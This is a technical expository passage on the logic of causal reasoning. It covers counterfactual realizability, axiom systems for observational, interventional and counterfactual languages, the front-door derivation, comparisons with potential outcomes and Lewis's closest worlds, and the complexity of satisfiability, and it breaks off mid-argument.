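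Another method changes the value of a cause that a mechanism receives as input. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine auditors who suspect that a traffic-camera system issues more speeding tickets to red cars. Colour could also affect tickets indirectly, if other road users react to red cars in a way that changes how fast those cars are driven. To isolate the direct effect, the auditors need to know how often drivers would get tickets if their cars appeared red in the footage but they drove as they would in blue cars. This is a nested counterfactual that combines two hypothetical worlds. The auditors can measure it by taking footage of blue cars and editing the colour to red. If the system issues tickets to 12% of the edited cars and 8% of the unedited ones, the direct effect is 4 percentage points, provided that nothing influences both the choice of colour and either speed or tickets.

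This partly answers the criticism of cross-world quantities. The auditors don't need independent background factors, because they can separate the colour shown to the system from the colour of the car. In a larger model with the colour of the pixels as an extra variable, the edit is an ordinary intervention. But the method assumes that the system gets information about the colour only from those pixels. It also requires a cause that can be split in this way, and nobody knows how to make a person's heart respond to exercise while their cholesterol responds as if they hadn't exercised.

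As the previous section explained for the PNS, a distribution that requires two versions of the same variable in one individual is not realizable, even if an experimenter can randomise every input to every mechanism separately. Raghavan and Bareinboim derive this limit from one physical assumption, that a unit, such as a person, can go through each mechanism only once. The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency are not realizable either, because each combines the actual outcome with a hypothetical one.

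Whether a distribution is realizable can depend on the causal graph. Suppose a college uses one program to decide on admission and another for scholarships, and applicants' names reveal their race. The college can send the same CV to the two programs under different names to measure how often an applicant would be admitted as a member of one group and refused a scholarship as a member of another. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated 1,000 pairs of such programs. When training penalised unfairness as measured by ordinary interventions, nearly half the pairs still showed a counterfactual disparity of more than 5%. When training penalised the counterfactual disparity, almost all met the counterfactual fairness requirement.

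If both programs instead read a summary written by a third program, the distribution is no longer realizable, because it would require two summaries of the same CV. This conclusion is too strict for deterministic software, since the college can run it again with the other name. The once-only assumption is much more plausible for patients.

In another simulation, a social media user wants to stay within her daily time limit, while the platform exploits her moods. She succeeds on 65% of days if she follows her inclination to use her phone or her computer, and on 70% if she picks a device at random. If she notes her inclination and learns which device is best given it, she reaches 75%. She reaches 80% if, before choosing, she also logs in on a random device to see which advertisements appear. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* develops this into a method for agents that learn by trial and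 error. The experimenter states which counterfactual actions are physically possible, and an algorithm discards redundant or inferior ones while keeping at least one that is optimal.

### Rungs between intervention and counterfactuals

Yang and Bareinboim use realizability to define two rungs between L2 and L3. Suppose a person's diet affects both their weight and their cholesterol. On rung 2.25, the experimenter records the diet a person would choose and then assigns one diet, which affects both outcomes. On rung 2.5, the experimenter can also make weight respond to one diet and cholesterol to another. Neither rung includes the same person's weight under two different diets. Ibeling and Icard define their languages by grammar alone, but Yang and Bareinboim also use the causal graph to determine which rung an expression belongs to.

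The same graph makes stronger claims on higher rungs. If diet is the only common cause of weight and cholesterol, and no hidden factor links any of the three, the graph implies the following:

- On rung 2.25, a person's chosen diet, their weight under diet 1 and their cholesterol under diet 1 are independent.
- On rung 2.5, the same is true of their chosen diet, their weight under diet 1 and their cholesterol under diet 2.
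- On rung 3, their two possible weights, taken together, are independent of their two possible cholesterol levels, taken together.

Experiments could in principle refute the claims on rungs 2.25 and 2.5, but not all of those on rung 3. Yang and Bareinboim therefore define a graphical model for each intermediate rung that includes only the testable claims, with a complete set of inference rules. A researcher who shares Robins and Richardson's worries can use a causal graph to answer some counterfactual questions without accepting everything it implies on rung 3.

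Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) show that rung 2.5 is also a limit on what we can calculate. With a suitable graph, we can calculate some L2 quantities from L1 data, some rung 2.25 quantities from L2 data, and some rung 2.5 quantities from rung 2.25 data. But no graph lets us calculate a quantity beyond rung 2.5 from data on that rung or below. The theorem assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability, which excludes cases like the copied coin. It also assumes that researchers know only the graph and not the form of the equations.

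Counterfactual data can still narrow the range of possible answers. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated a traffic camera with three car colours and compared ordinary experimental data with data from edited footage. For the nested counterfactual behind the direct effect, ordinary data left a range of values, and the edited footage reduced it to the true value, 0.686. They also estimated the probability that a driver would have got a particular result with a different car colour, given the actual colour and result. This probability is beyond rung 2.5, and the edited footage narrowed its range around the true value, 0.395, but not to a single value.

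## Axioms for each language, and other models they describe

Researchers have to work out what follows from whichever causal assumptions they accept. There are infinitely many SCMs, so nobody can test an entailment by checking them one at a time. With an axiom system, researchers can prove entailments instead. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom, a premise or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. The systems below need only one rule, modus ponens, which allows us to infer ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ".

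A system is sound if every sentence it proves is valid, and complete if it proves every valid sentence. Mossé and colleagues describe much of causal inference as deduction, in which assumptions and data entail a conclusion. In a complete system, every conclusion that follows from finitely many assumptions and data has a proof. If there is no proof, some SCM fits all the premises but violates the conclusion, so the researcher needs another assumption to derive it.

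### Principles without probabilities

The causal axioms started out as principles about a single background setting. David Galles and Pearl introduced and named the first three in this list:

- Effectiveness: [α ∧ X=x] X=x. Setting X to x makes X equal to x.
- Composition: if [α] W=w and [α] Y=y, then [α ∧ W=w] Y=y. Forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.
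- Reversibility: if [α ∧ W=w] Y=y and [α ∧ Y=y] W=w, then [α] Y=y, where W and Y are different variables.
- Acyclicity: if X₀ affects X₁, X₁ affects X₂, and so on up to Xₖ, then Xₖ does not affect X₀.

Here X affects Y if changing X changes Y for some background setting and some way of holding other variables fixed. Definiteness is the further principle that each variable has exactly one value under each intervention.

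In the treatment example, we used composition with an empty α to conclude that the treated survivors would also survive if an official gave the drug to everyone.

A model with X := Y and Y := X violates reversibility. Setting either variable to 1 makes the other equal to 1, but without an intervention both may also be 0, a second solution to the equations that reversibility excludes.

In a recursive model, we don't need reversibility as a separate axiom. Suppose its two premises are true. By acyclicity, at least one of W and Y doesn't affect the other. If W doesn't affect Y, we can stop intervening on W and Y will still be y. If Y doesn't affect W, we can stop intervening on Y and W will still be w. In that case, by composition, forcing W to be w makes no difference to Y, so Y is y under α alone, just as it is under α ∧ W=w.

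In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, Halpern proved that definiteness, effectiveness, composition and reversibility, together with ordinary propositional logic, are complete for models whose equations have a unique solution under every intervention. Replacing reversibility with acyclicity gives a complete system for recursive models.

He also showed that forbidding two variables from affecting each other doesn't rule out longer cycles. His example has three variables in a ring, each with values 0, 1 and 2. Each variable is 2 if the next one is 1, and otherwise 0. The equations never produce a 1, so a variable can be 1 only if an intervention sets it to 1. This changes one neighbour to 2, and the effect stops there. No two variables affect each other, and every intervention has a unique solution, but influence still runs all the way round the ring. Larger rings behave the same way, so the acyclicity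 axiom has to cover cycles of every length.

### Axioms for L1 and L3

Ibeling and Icard call their systems AX1, AX2 and AX3, one for each language. AX1 has three axioms about probability:

- Non-negativity: P(ε) ≥ 0.
- Additivity: P(ε ∧ ζ) + P(ε ∧ ¬ζ) = P(ε).
- Equivalence: P(ε) = P(ζ) whenever the events ε and ζ are logically equivalent.

It also includes propositional logic and sixteen axioms of arithmetic. For example, the order of addition doesn't matter, 0 and 1 are different, and a product is 0 only if one of its factors is 0. There is no axiom that an event that is certain to happen has probability 1, because the language defines 1 as the probability of such an event.

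AX1 was new even for ordinary probability. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo had left open how to axiomatise their logic with products. Aleksandar Perović and colleagues found a complete system in 2008, but it uses a rule with infinitely many premises. AX1 was the first complete system for such a language in which all proofs are finite.

AX3 has the same axioms, applied to the events of L3, and one more. The deterministic causal principles enter through the equivalence axiom, because they determine which L3 events are equivalent. By composition, for instance, "took the drug and would survive if given it" is equivalent to "took the drug and survived". This gives a short proof of the subtraction formula from the section on the three languages, where X has two values:

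1. P([X=1] Y=1 ∧ X=0) + P([X=1] Y=1 ∧ X=1) = P([X=1] Y=1), by additivity and equivalence.
2. P([X=1] Y=1 ∧ X=1) = P(X=1 ∧ Y=1), by composition and equivalence.
3. P([X=1] Y=1 ∧ X=0) = P([X=1] Y=1) − P(X=1 ∧ Y=1), by arithmetic.

The deterministic principles apply to each background setting separately, and we can't simply put "with positive probability" in front of each part. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) contains a counterexample for reversibility with two variables, L and R. R might be 1 if we set L to 1, and L might be 1 if we set R to 1, but these possibilities come from different cases, and L and R are never both 1 without an intervention.

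The extra axiom of AX3 forbids circles of causal influence. If x stands for X=x, and x′ and y′ are different values from x and y, its two-variable case is

P([x]y ∧ [x′]y′) > 0 → P([y]x ∧ [y′]x′) = 0.

If changing X from x to x′ would change Y from y to y′ for some positive proportion of the population, then changing Y must not change X in the corresponding way for any positive proportion. The general axiom rules out circles of influence of any length, and allows other variables to be held fixed at each step.

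This axiom requires more than acyclicity in each background setting. Suppose that poor sleep causes anxiety in half of a population, and anxiety causes poor sleep in the other half. Each person's equations are acyclic, but no single order of the two variables works for everyone. A recursive SCM needs one order for all background settings, so AX3 excludes this population. This restriction is substantial, because such a population seems possible. To describe it with a recursive model, we would need more detailed variables, such as sleep on Monday and anxiety on Tuesday.

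### Why L2 needs its own inequalities

Every valid L2 sentence has a proof in AX3, but the proof may use L3 sentences. AX2 uses only L2 sentences, so it can't include additivity or the axiom against circles in the forms above, because those forms combine different interventions in one event.

Additivity is easy to adapt by keeping both parts under the same intervention:

P([α](β ∧ γ)) + P([α](β ∧ ¬γ)) = P([α]β).

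AX2 replaces the axiom against cycles with one requiring that any finite set of variables have an order in which intervening on later variables doesn't change the probabilities of earlier ones. L2 can express this as a disjunction over all possible orders.

These changes leave a gap. Suppose someone claims that everyone takes a drug and survives, but that everyone would die if an official gave the drug to everyone. Each half of the claim describes a valid probability distribution, and we can put X before Y in the causal order. But the claim is impossible, because giving the drug to people who take it anyway changes nothing. In AX3, we can refute it by using the subtraction formula to calculate the proportion of patients who didn't take the drug but would survive with it. The result is 0 − 1, and a probability can't be negative.

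L2 can't mention that group of patients, but it can express their proportion as a difference between two L2 probabilities. AX2 therefore needs a separate axiom to state that the difference isn't negative:

P([x]y) − P(x ∧ y) ≥ 0.

In the treatment example, the difference is 0.25 − 0.215 = 0.035, the proportion of patients who are resistant and untreated.

With three variables, there are inequalities such as

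P([x ∧ y]z) − P([y](x ∧ z)) − P([x](y ∧ z)) + P(x ∧ y ∧ z) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the probability of the L3 event that Z would be z if we set X to x and Y to y, but setting Y and Z wouldn't make X equal to x, and setting X and Z wouldn't make Y equal to y. To calculate it, we start with the probability of the first condition, subtract the probabilities of the two ways of violating the others, and add back the overlap, which we subtracted twice. The axiom is named after this method, inclusion-exclusion, and covers all finite sets of variables.

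### How the completeness proof works

Ibeling and Icard prove AX3 complete by showing that every consistent sentence, meaning one that AX3 doesn't refute, has a model. This is enough because if AX3 failed to prove some valid sentence, the negation of that sentence would be consistent and would therefore have a model. That is impossible, since a valid sentence is true in every model.

The proof starts with a consistent sentence φ and considers descriptions of how a background setting responds to interventions on the variables in φ. Each description gives the value of every variable under every intervention. For two variables with two values each, there are nine interventions, including the empty one, and four possible results for each. That makes 4⁹ = 262,144 descriptions, but only twelve are possible in a recursive model. Eight of these have X first, as in the section on collapse, and eight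 have Y first. Four belong to both groups because neither variable affects the other.

Every event in φ is equivalent to a disjunction of complete descriptions, no two of which can be true together. We can therefore prove from the axioms that the event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those descriptions. Substituting these sums into φ gives polynomial equations and inequalities whose unknowns are the probabilities of the descriptions. The unknowns must also be non-negative and add up to 1.

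If such a system has no solution in the real numbers, the axioms need to be strong enough to refute φ. To show that they are, the proof uses the Positivstellensatz, a theorem that Gilbert Stengle published in 1974. By this theorem, whenever a finite set of polynomial conditions has no real solution, we can combine the conditions into an expression that must be positive if they all hold, but that equals 0 when we multiply it out.

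For example, the sentence P(Y=1) · P(Y=0) > 1/4 is unsatisfiable. If p is the probability that Y=1, it requires p − p² − 1/4 to be positive. Adding the square (p − 1/2)², which can't be negative, should keep the total positive. But

(p − p² − 1/4) + (p − 1/2)² = 0

for every p. The arithmetic axioms are enough to carry out both calculations, so AX1 refutes the sentence. The same method refutes any unsolvable system, which means that the system we get from a consistent φ must have a solution.

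The last step turns the solution into an SCM. The model has a single background variable, whose values are the descriptions with positive probability. Each description specifies how every variable responds, which determines the equations for that value of the background variable. The axiom against circles guarantees that one causal order works for all these equations. For example, if φ requires X to be a fair coin and the PNS to be 1, the solution gives probability 1/2 to "X is 1 and Y copies X" and 1/2 to "X is 0 and Y copies X". The resulting model is the copied coin from the section on collapse.

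For AX2, the unknowns are the probabilities of each intervention's results. To build a model from them, Ibeling and Icard use a 2006 theorem by Jin Tian, Changsung Kang and Pearl, which characterises the sets of interventional distributions that an SCM can produce. The theorem's conditions include the inclusion-exclusion inequalities.

These results establish only weak completeness, which covers conclusions from finitely many premises. Consider the infinite list

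P(Y=1) > 0, P(Y=1) ≤ 1/2, P(Y=1) ≤ 1/3, P(Y=1) ≤ 1/4, …

No model satisfies the whole list, but any finite part of it can be satisfied by making P(Y=1) small enough, so the languages are not compact. The whole list entails a contradiction, but a sound system with finite proofs can't derive it, because each proof uses only finitely many premises. This limitation does little harm in practice, because a researcher can write down only finitely many assumptions.

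### The front-door derivation

Pearl's smoking example from the section on expressive power shows how the axioms produce a causal conclusion from records. In it, smoking (X) affects cancer (Y) only through tar (Z), and hidden factors may influence both smoking and cancer. That section explained premises 1 and 5 of the full list:

1. P([x]z) = P(z | x).
2. P([x]y | [x]z) = P([x ∧ z]y). If everyone smoked, the people who then had a certain amount of tar would get cancer as often as if we had given everyone that amount.
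3. P([x ∧ z]y) = P([z]y). Once we fix the amount of tar, smoking makes no further difference to cancer.
4. P([z]y | [z]x) = P(y | x ∧ z). Among people with the same smoking habits, fixing the amount of tar leads to the cancer rate that the records show for that amount.
5. P([z]x) = P(x).

A later section explains how a causal graph justifies such premises. Here we take them as given, and assume that every combination of smoking and tar has a positive probability. Σ_z is the sum over all values z of Z. We want to express P([x]y) using only L1 probabilities.

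First, Z has exactly one value under the intervention, so we can split the event by that value, using definiteness, equivalence and additivity:

P([x]y) = Σ_z P([x](y ∧ z)).

The definition of conditional probability turns each term into a product:

P([x]y) = Σ_z P([x]z) · P([x]y | [x]z).

Premise 1 replaces the first factor, and premises 2 and 3 replace the second:

P([x]y) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P([z]y).

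The remaining interventional probability is the effect of tar on cancer. We split it in the same way, this time by smoking, and write x* for the values of X so as not to confuse them with the value x in the question:

P([z]y) = Σ_x* P([z]x*) · P([z]y | [z]x*).

Premises 5 and 4 replace the two factors:

P([z]y) = Σ_x* P(x*) · P(y | x* ∧ z).

Substituting this into the earlier equation gives the front-door formula:

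P([x]y) = Σ_z P(z | x) · Σ_x* P(x*) · P(y | x* ∧ z).

For example, suppose half the population smokes, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. The recorded cancer rates are 30% for smokers with tar, 20% for smokers without it, 20% for non-smokers with tar and 10% for non-smokers without it. Overall, 29% of smokers and 11% of non-smokers get cancer, a gap of 18 percentage points.

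The inner sum gives a cancer rate of 25% if everyone had tar and 15% if nobody did. If everyone smoked, 90% would have tar, and the cancer rate would be 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 15% = 24%. If nobody smoked, it would be 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 15% = 16%. Smoking therefore accounts for 8 of the 18 points, and the hidden factors account for the rest.

Ibeling and Icard point out that this derivation uses none of the axioms that distinguish SCMs from weaker accounts of causation. No step relies on composition or acyclicity. The five premises contain all the causal knowledge, and the rest of the derivation is probability theory applied under one intervention at a time.

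This would change if we weakened premise 1 to P([x]z) = P([x]z | x). Under the weaker premise, if everyone were made to smoke, tar would be as common among actual smokers as in the whole population. This doesn't involve the tar that smokers actually have, so to relate it to the records we need composition, which implies that making smokers smoke leaves their tar unchanged.

### Models that keep only some of the principles

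The languages don't refer to equations, so we can also interpret them in other kinds of models. A model only has to specify what would happen to each individual under each intervention, and how probable each kind of individual is. The table shows which principles are valid in several classes of models.

| Models | Effectiveness | Composition | Reversibility | Acyclicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive SCMs | yes | yes | yes | yes |
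| SCMs with unique solutions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Programs in general | yes | no | no | no |
| Programs with the restrictions below | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Potential outcomes in general | yes | no | no | no |
| Closest worlds in general | yes | yes | no | no |
| Recursive closest-world models | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program uses random bits to compute a value for each variable. To intervene on X, we fix its value, prevent the program from changing it, and run the rest of the code as before. Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, recommend programs for situations with an unknown number of objects. For instance, if a radar screen shows several blips, we may want to know whether two aircraft would have been dangerously close had there been five more in the area. An ordinary SCM with a fixed, finite list of variables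 cannot naturally represent this question.

Programs don't always satisfy composition. For example, a program might start by checking whether X already has a value, then set Y to 0 if it does and set both X and Y to 1 otherwise. Without an intervention, X and Y are both 1. But if we fix X at 1, the value it would have had anyway, Y becomes 0 because the check detects the intervention.

Ibeling and Icard exclude such behaviour with three restrictions. Fixing variables at the values they would have had anyway must change nothing, the variables must have a time order that causal influence respects, and the program must produce a value for every variable under every intervention. They then prove that every program meeting these restrictions has the same probabilities under every computable intervention as some computable SCM, and vice versa. An SCM is computable if its background consists of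 independent fair coin flips and an algorithm can calculate its equations.

Ibeling and Icard conclude that AX1, AX2 and AX3 are also sound and complete for the restricted programs. The completeness proof needs no change, because a solvable system of polynomial conditions always has a computable solution. But the restriction on fixing variables is composition in another form, so the theorem doesn't show that simulators satisfy composition automatically. Anyone who uses a simulator to answer counterfactual questions has to check that it satisfies composition. The front-door derivation is valid even for programs that violate composition, provided that the five premises are true.

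### Potential outcomes

In the Neyman–Rubin tradition, a model is a table of individuals and their potential outcomes, with a probability for each individual. The outcomes needn't come from equations, and the table may leave out some interventions. In *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, Ibeling and Icard (2023) show that, assuming effectiveness, an SCM with unique solutions can represent such a table if and only if we can fill in all the missing outcomes without violating composition or reversibility.

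Potential-outcome models and SCMs also differ in their axioms. AX1 plus effectiveness is complete for potential-outcome models in general. Adding composition and reversibility gives a complete system for SCMs with unique solutions, and then adding the axiom that rules out cycles gives AX3.

No SCM can represent a table whose only patient takes a drug and survives, but would die if we gave them the drug and would still take it if we made them die. The last condition means only that the outcome doesn't affect the treatment. The table violates composition, since giving the drug to someone who takes it anyway kills them. It also violates reversibility, under which the two hypothetical responses imply that the patient actually dies.

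Ibeling and Icard explain the violation by supposing that the drug comes in two versions. The patient takes one version and survives, while the intervention uses the other, which is fatal. An SCM that distinguishes the versions can represent this case, and the violation appears only when we treat both versions as "the drug". Ibeling and Icard prove that such an explanation is always available, because every potential-outcome model is a coarser description of some model that an SCM can represent.

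Statisticians already rule out such cases with the consistency assumption, under which a person's observed outcome equals their potential outcome under the treatment they received. This is composition with an empty α. Wang and colleagues note that consistency presumes a well-defined treatment, and give obesity as a standard example of a treatment that is not well defined. People can reach the same weight in different ways, and these may have different effects on heart disease.

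Composition can also be an unstated premise in a familiar argument. Suppose researchers randomly prescribe a drug, but not everyone follows the prescription. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed how to estimate the drug's average effect among compliers, the people who take it if and only if the researchers prescribe it. We divide the prescription's effect on the outcome by its effect on taking the drug. The usual assumptions are that nobody does the opposite of what the researchers prescribe, and that the prescription affects the outcome only through the drug.

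In potential-outcome models, these two assumptions don't guarantee that the estimate equals the true effect among compliers. Ibeling and Icard construct a family of models that satisfy both assumptions, agree on everything an experiment can test, and always give an estimate of 1/2. But the true effect among compliers is 1/2 + ε, where ε can be anything from 0 to 1/4. In these models, the drug can have one effect when researchers intervene on both the prescription and the drug, and another when they intervene on the drug alone.

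The missing step follows from composition. If we intervene on the drug alone, the prescription still takes some value, and by composition we could fix it at that value without changing the outcome. By the second assumption, we could also fix it at the other value without changing the outcome. So the outcome is the same whether or not we also intervene on the prescription. The argument by Imbens and Angrist is correct for SCMs, but in the more general framework it needs composition as an extra premise.

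### Lewis's closest worlds

For David Lewis, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true in a world if B is true in all the closest worlds where A is true. Halpern's *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) compares this account with structural equations, using the example of a forest fire after a lightning strike and a dropped match. The equations determine which worlds count as close. If either cause is enough for a fire, the closest world without the match is one where lightning strikes and the forest still burns. If a fire needs both causes, the closest world without the match has lightning but no fire.

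Effectiveness holds on Lewis's account because A is true in every world where A is true. Composition also holds, because if W is w in all the closest worlds where A is true, then those are also the closest worlds where both A and W=w are true, so supposing W=w as well as A doesn't change what else would be true. Definiteness requires Robert Stalnaker's extra assumption that there is always a single closest world. Otherwise, a coin that nobody flipped might land heads in one closest world and tails in another, and neither "it would have landed heads" nor "it would have landed tails" would be true.

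Reversibility can fail even if the closest world is always unique. Halpern's example has three variables, all of which are actually 0. The next closest world is (1, 0, 0), followed by (1, 1, 1), and all others are further away. If we set the first and second variables to 1, the closest world is (1, 1, 1), so the third is 1. If we set the first and third to 1, we reach the same world, so the second is 1. Reversibility would then require the second variable to be 1 when we set only the first to 1. But the closest world in that case is (1, 0, 0), where the second variable is 0.

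We can exclude such cases by requiring the variables to have a causal order, so that setting a later variable never changes an earlier one in the closest world. Halpern proves that the resulting models have the same valid formulas as recursive SCMs, as long as the antecedents only set variables to values. Lewis's own language also allows antecedents with "or", such as "if the candidate had chosen a different running mate or spent the money more wisely", which have no obvious meaning in an SCM.

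This agreement depends on the causal order. Galles and Pearl had compared the two accounts by their axioms, but ignored Lewis's axiom about "or" in antecedents because their language couldn't express it. Halpern found that this was a mistake, since a proof can use the axiom even if its conclusion doesn't contain "or". He gives a formula in the restricted language that is valid on Lewis's account but not in SCMs with unique solutions and no causal order. Reversibility is valid in those SCMs but not on Lewis's account, so neither set of principles contains the other.

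## How hard it is to reason in each language

A complete axiom system guarantees that every conclusion that follows has a proof, but finding the proof may take far too long. For example, the list of descriptions in the completeness proof has 262,144 entries for two variables with two values each. With three such variables, there are 27 interventions with eight possible results each, so the list has 8²⁷ entries, or about 2 × 10²⁴.

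To find out how much of this work is avoidable, computer scientists study the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a given sentence is true in at least one recursive SCM. They ask how the time or memory needed in the worst case grows with the sentence's length n. They consider polynomial growth, such as n³, manageable, but not exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. A method for deciding satisfiability also decides entailment, as the first section explained.

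### Six classes of problems

The results below sort satisfiability problems into six classes:

- NP: whenever the answer is "yes", there is a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For a formula of ordinary propositional logic, the certificate is an assignment of truth values that makes it true.
- NP^PP: like NP, except that the checking program may call a counting oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that can count in one step how many assignments satisfy a formula.
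- PSPACE: a computer can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP: like NP, except that the certificate and the checking time may be exponentially long.
- ∃R: one can translate the problem in polynomial time into the question whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in the real numbers.
- succ-∃R: like ∃R, except that the system of equations and inequalities may be exponentially long, as long as a short circuit can generate any part of it on request.

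A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. Complete problems are therefore the hardest in their class.

NP lies inside all the other classes. NP^PP and ∃R both lie inside PSPACE, which lies inside NEXP, which lies inside succ-∃R. Dörfler and colleagues note that the relation between NP^PP and ∃R is unknown. Complexity theorists widely believe that NP^PP, PSPACE and NEXP are different classes, but no one has proved it.

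How hard it is to reason in a language depends on its rung and on the arithmetic it allows outside P( ). The section on expressive power compared four versions: comparisons of probabilities, comparisons of conditional probabilities, sums, and polynomials. L1, L2 and L3 as Ibeling and Icard defined them allow polynomials, but each has a version with less arithmetic that is easier to reason in.

### Small models

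Ibeling and Icard showed that no sentence needs a large model. Take the sentence

P([X=1] Y=1) = 0.25 ∧ P([X=0] Y=1) = 0.4,

which is true in the treatment example. That model has sixteen background settings, but three kinds of patients are enough to make the sentence true: 25% who survive either way, 15% who survive only without the drug, and 60% who die either way. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) falls from 0.075 to 0 in the smaller model, which doesn't matter because the sentence doesn't mention it.

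In the general argument, any model of a sentence gives a probability to each event the sentence mentions. With these event probabilities fixed, the probabilities of the different kinds of background setting are unknowns that must satisfy one linear equation for each event and one more that makes them add up to 1. By a standard fact of linear algebra, if such a system has a non-negative solution, it has one with at most as many nonzero unknowns as equations. A sentence therefore never needs more kinds of background setting than it has symbols. This also holds for sentences with polynomials, because each event in the sentence keeps its original probability and so each polynomial keeps its value.

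The descriptions of background settings can be short as well. They only have to cover the interventions and variables in the sentence, and they can group together any values of a variable that aren't mentioned there. Each description is a table with a row for every intervention and a column for every variable. To check whether it fits a given causal order, we go through the columns in that order. If two rows agree on all earlier variables and neither intervenes on the current variable, they must agree on the current variable too.

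Ibeling and Icard's algorithm goes through every causal order and every small set of descriptions that fits it. For each combination, it writes down the polynomial conditions that the probabilities must meet and tests whether they have a solution, using John Canny's 1988 method. There are exponentially many combinations, but the algorithm checks them one at a time and reuses its memory. Satisfiability is therefore in PSPACE for all three languages. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo had found the same upper bound for probability alone, but neither result ruled out that L3 is harder than L1.

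### Turning causal questions into probabilistic ones

Mossé and colleagues proved that it isn't harder. Their method turns a causal sentence into a purely probabilistic one. Suppose a trial finds survival rates of 25% with a drug and 40% without it, and somebody claims that the drug would save 30% of patients:

P([X=1] Y=1) = 0.25 ∧ P([X=0] Y=1) = 0.4 ∧ P([X=1] Y=1 ∧ [X=0] Y=0) = 0.3.

There are four possible descriptions of a patient, which we can treat as the values of a new variable T. Patients with T=1 live either way, the drug would save those with T=2 and kill those with T=3, and those with T=4 die either way. The L3 sentence becomes an L1 sentence:

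P(T=1 ∨ T=2) = 0.25 ∧ P(T=1 ∨ T=3) = 0.4 ∧ P(T=2) = 0.3.

This is unsatisfiable, because T=2 can't be more probable than "T=1 or T=2". So the claim contradicts the trial.

With more variables, a full list of descriptions would be too long, but small models let us use a short one. A certificate consists of a causal order and this short list, and the computer checks that every description fits the order. In the example, an order with Y before X would leave only T=1 and T=4, since treatment could then not affect survival. The computer next replaces each causal event with the disjunction of the descriptions that make it true. If the resulting L1 sentence is satisfiable, its solution gives a probability for each description, and from these we can build an SCM, as in the completeness proof. Causal reasoning is needed only to decide which descriptions are possible and which events they make true,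 and the rest is ordinary probability.

The translation works for any of the four kinds of arithmetic, and the cost depends on which kind we choose.

In languages that only compare or add probabilities, satisfiability is NP-complete on every rung. It is in NP because the certificate can include the probabilities themselves, since a solvable system of linear conditions has a solution in fractions with reasonably few digits. It is NP-hard because we can encode any propositional formula by replacing each variable x with the inequality P(X=1) > 0. Reasoning about sums of counterfactual probabilities is therefore exactly as hard as reasoning in propositional logic. Halpern had already found the same for structural equations without probabilities.

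If the language allows polynomials, the probabilities that satisfy a sentence may be too long to write down. Suppose a sentence sets the probability of the first of 31 events to 1/2, and the probability of each later event to the square of the one before. The sentence is short, but the last probability is 1/2^(2³⁰), which takes over a billion digits to write in binary. Other sentences force a probability to be irrational. A certificate can still list the descriptions with positive probability, but deciding whether suitable probabilities exist is still a problem about real numbers. Mossé and colleagues proved that satisfiability is ∃R-complete on every rung, which also settled the exact complexity of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo's logic with products.

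Comparisons of conditional probabilities are already ∃R-complete, although they contain neither addition nor multiplication. They can express both. If P(B) > 0, the equation P(A | B) = P(A) makes the probability of "A and B" the product of the separate probabilities, and if A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is their sum. Mossé and colleagues start from a known ∃R-complete problem in which the unknowns lie between 1/2 and 2 and all equations have the form x + y = z or xy = 1. If there are n unknowns, an event with probability x/(2n) represents x. To express xy = 1, they require the events representing x and y to be independent and to occur together with probability 1/(4n²). For n = 2, for example, the solution x = 1/2 and y = 2 gives events with probabilities 1/8 and 1/2, which occur together with probability 1/16.

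Other ∃R-complete problems include deciding whether some choice of weights brings a neural network's total error on given data below a threshold.

### A sign for summation

These results depend on writing every sum out in full. With 30 two-valued variables in place of Z, the average in the adjustment formula has 2³⁰ terms, about a billion, when written out, but it fits on one line with Σ. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz, 2023) points out that Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm for calculating the effects of interventions would take exponential rather than polynomial time if it had to write out its sums.

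They therefore add Σ to the grammar. It makes no difference to expressive power as long as every variable has a fixed, finite set of values, because one can always write the sum out. But it can make sentences exponentially shorter. For example,

Σ_x,z (P([Z=z] X=x) − P(X=x))² = 0

states that intervening on Z never changes the distribution of X. A sum of squares is 0 only if every square is 0, so this one equation replaces a separate equation for each pair of values. The same trick can state that a joint distribution factorises in the way a causal graph requires. Van der Zander and colleagues use such equations to express, in a sentence of polynomial length, the claim that the front-door formula is correct for a given graph.

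The shorter notation makes reasoning harder, since we measure difficulty relative to the length of the sentence. Dörfler and colleagues found that with this notation, the three rungs differ in difficulty when the language allows comparisons or sums, assuming that the complexity classes involved are different.

**L1 is NP^PP-complete.** The summation sign lets a sentence count. For example,

Σ_y₁ Σ_y₂ P(Y₁=y₁ ∨ Y₂=y₂) = 3

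is valid. Whatever values Y₁ and Y₂ actually have, three of the four choices of y₁ and y₂ make the disjunction true. The number 3 is the number of ways to make "or" true. If we put a complicated formula with 100 variables inside P( ), the sentence is still short, but evaluating it means counting how many of 2¹⁰⁰ assignments satisfy the formula. Small models survive, because each sum is still a linear combination of the unknown probabilities. A certificate can therefore specify the model, and the oracle does the counting. Finding the most probable values of some variables in a Bayesian network, given evidence about others, belongs to the same class. If negation (and with it disjunction) may not occur inside P( ), the counting becomes easy and the problem is only NP-complete.

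**L2 is PSPACE-complete.** Interventions can imitate the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". Suppose Y comes before X in the causal order, and consider

Σ_y P([Y=y] X≠Y) = 2.

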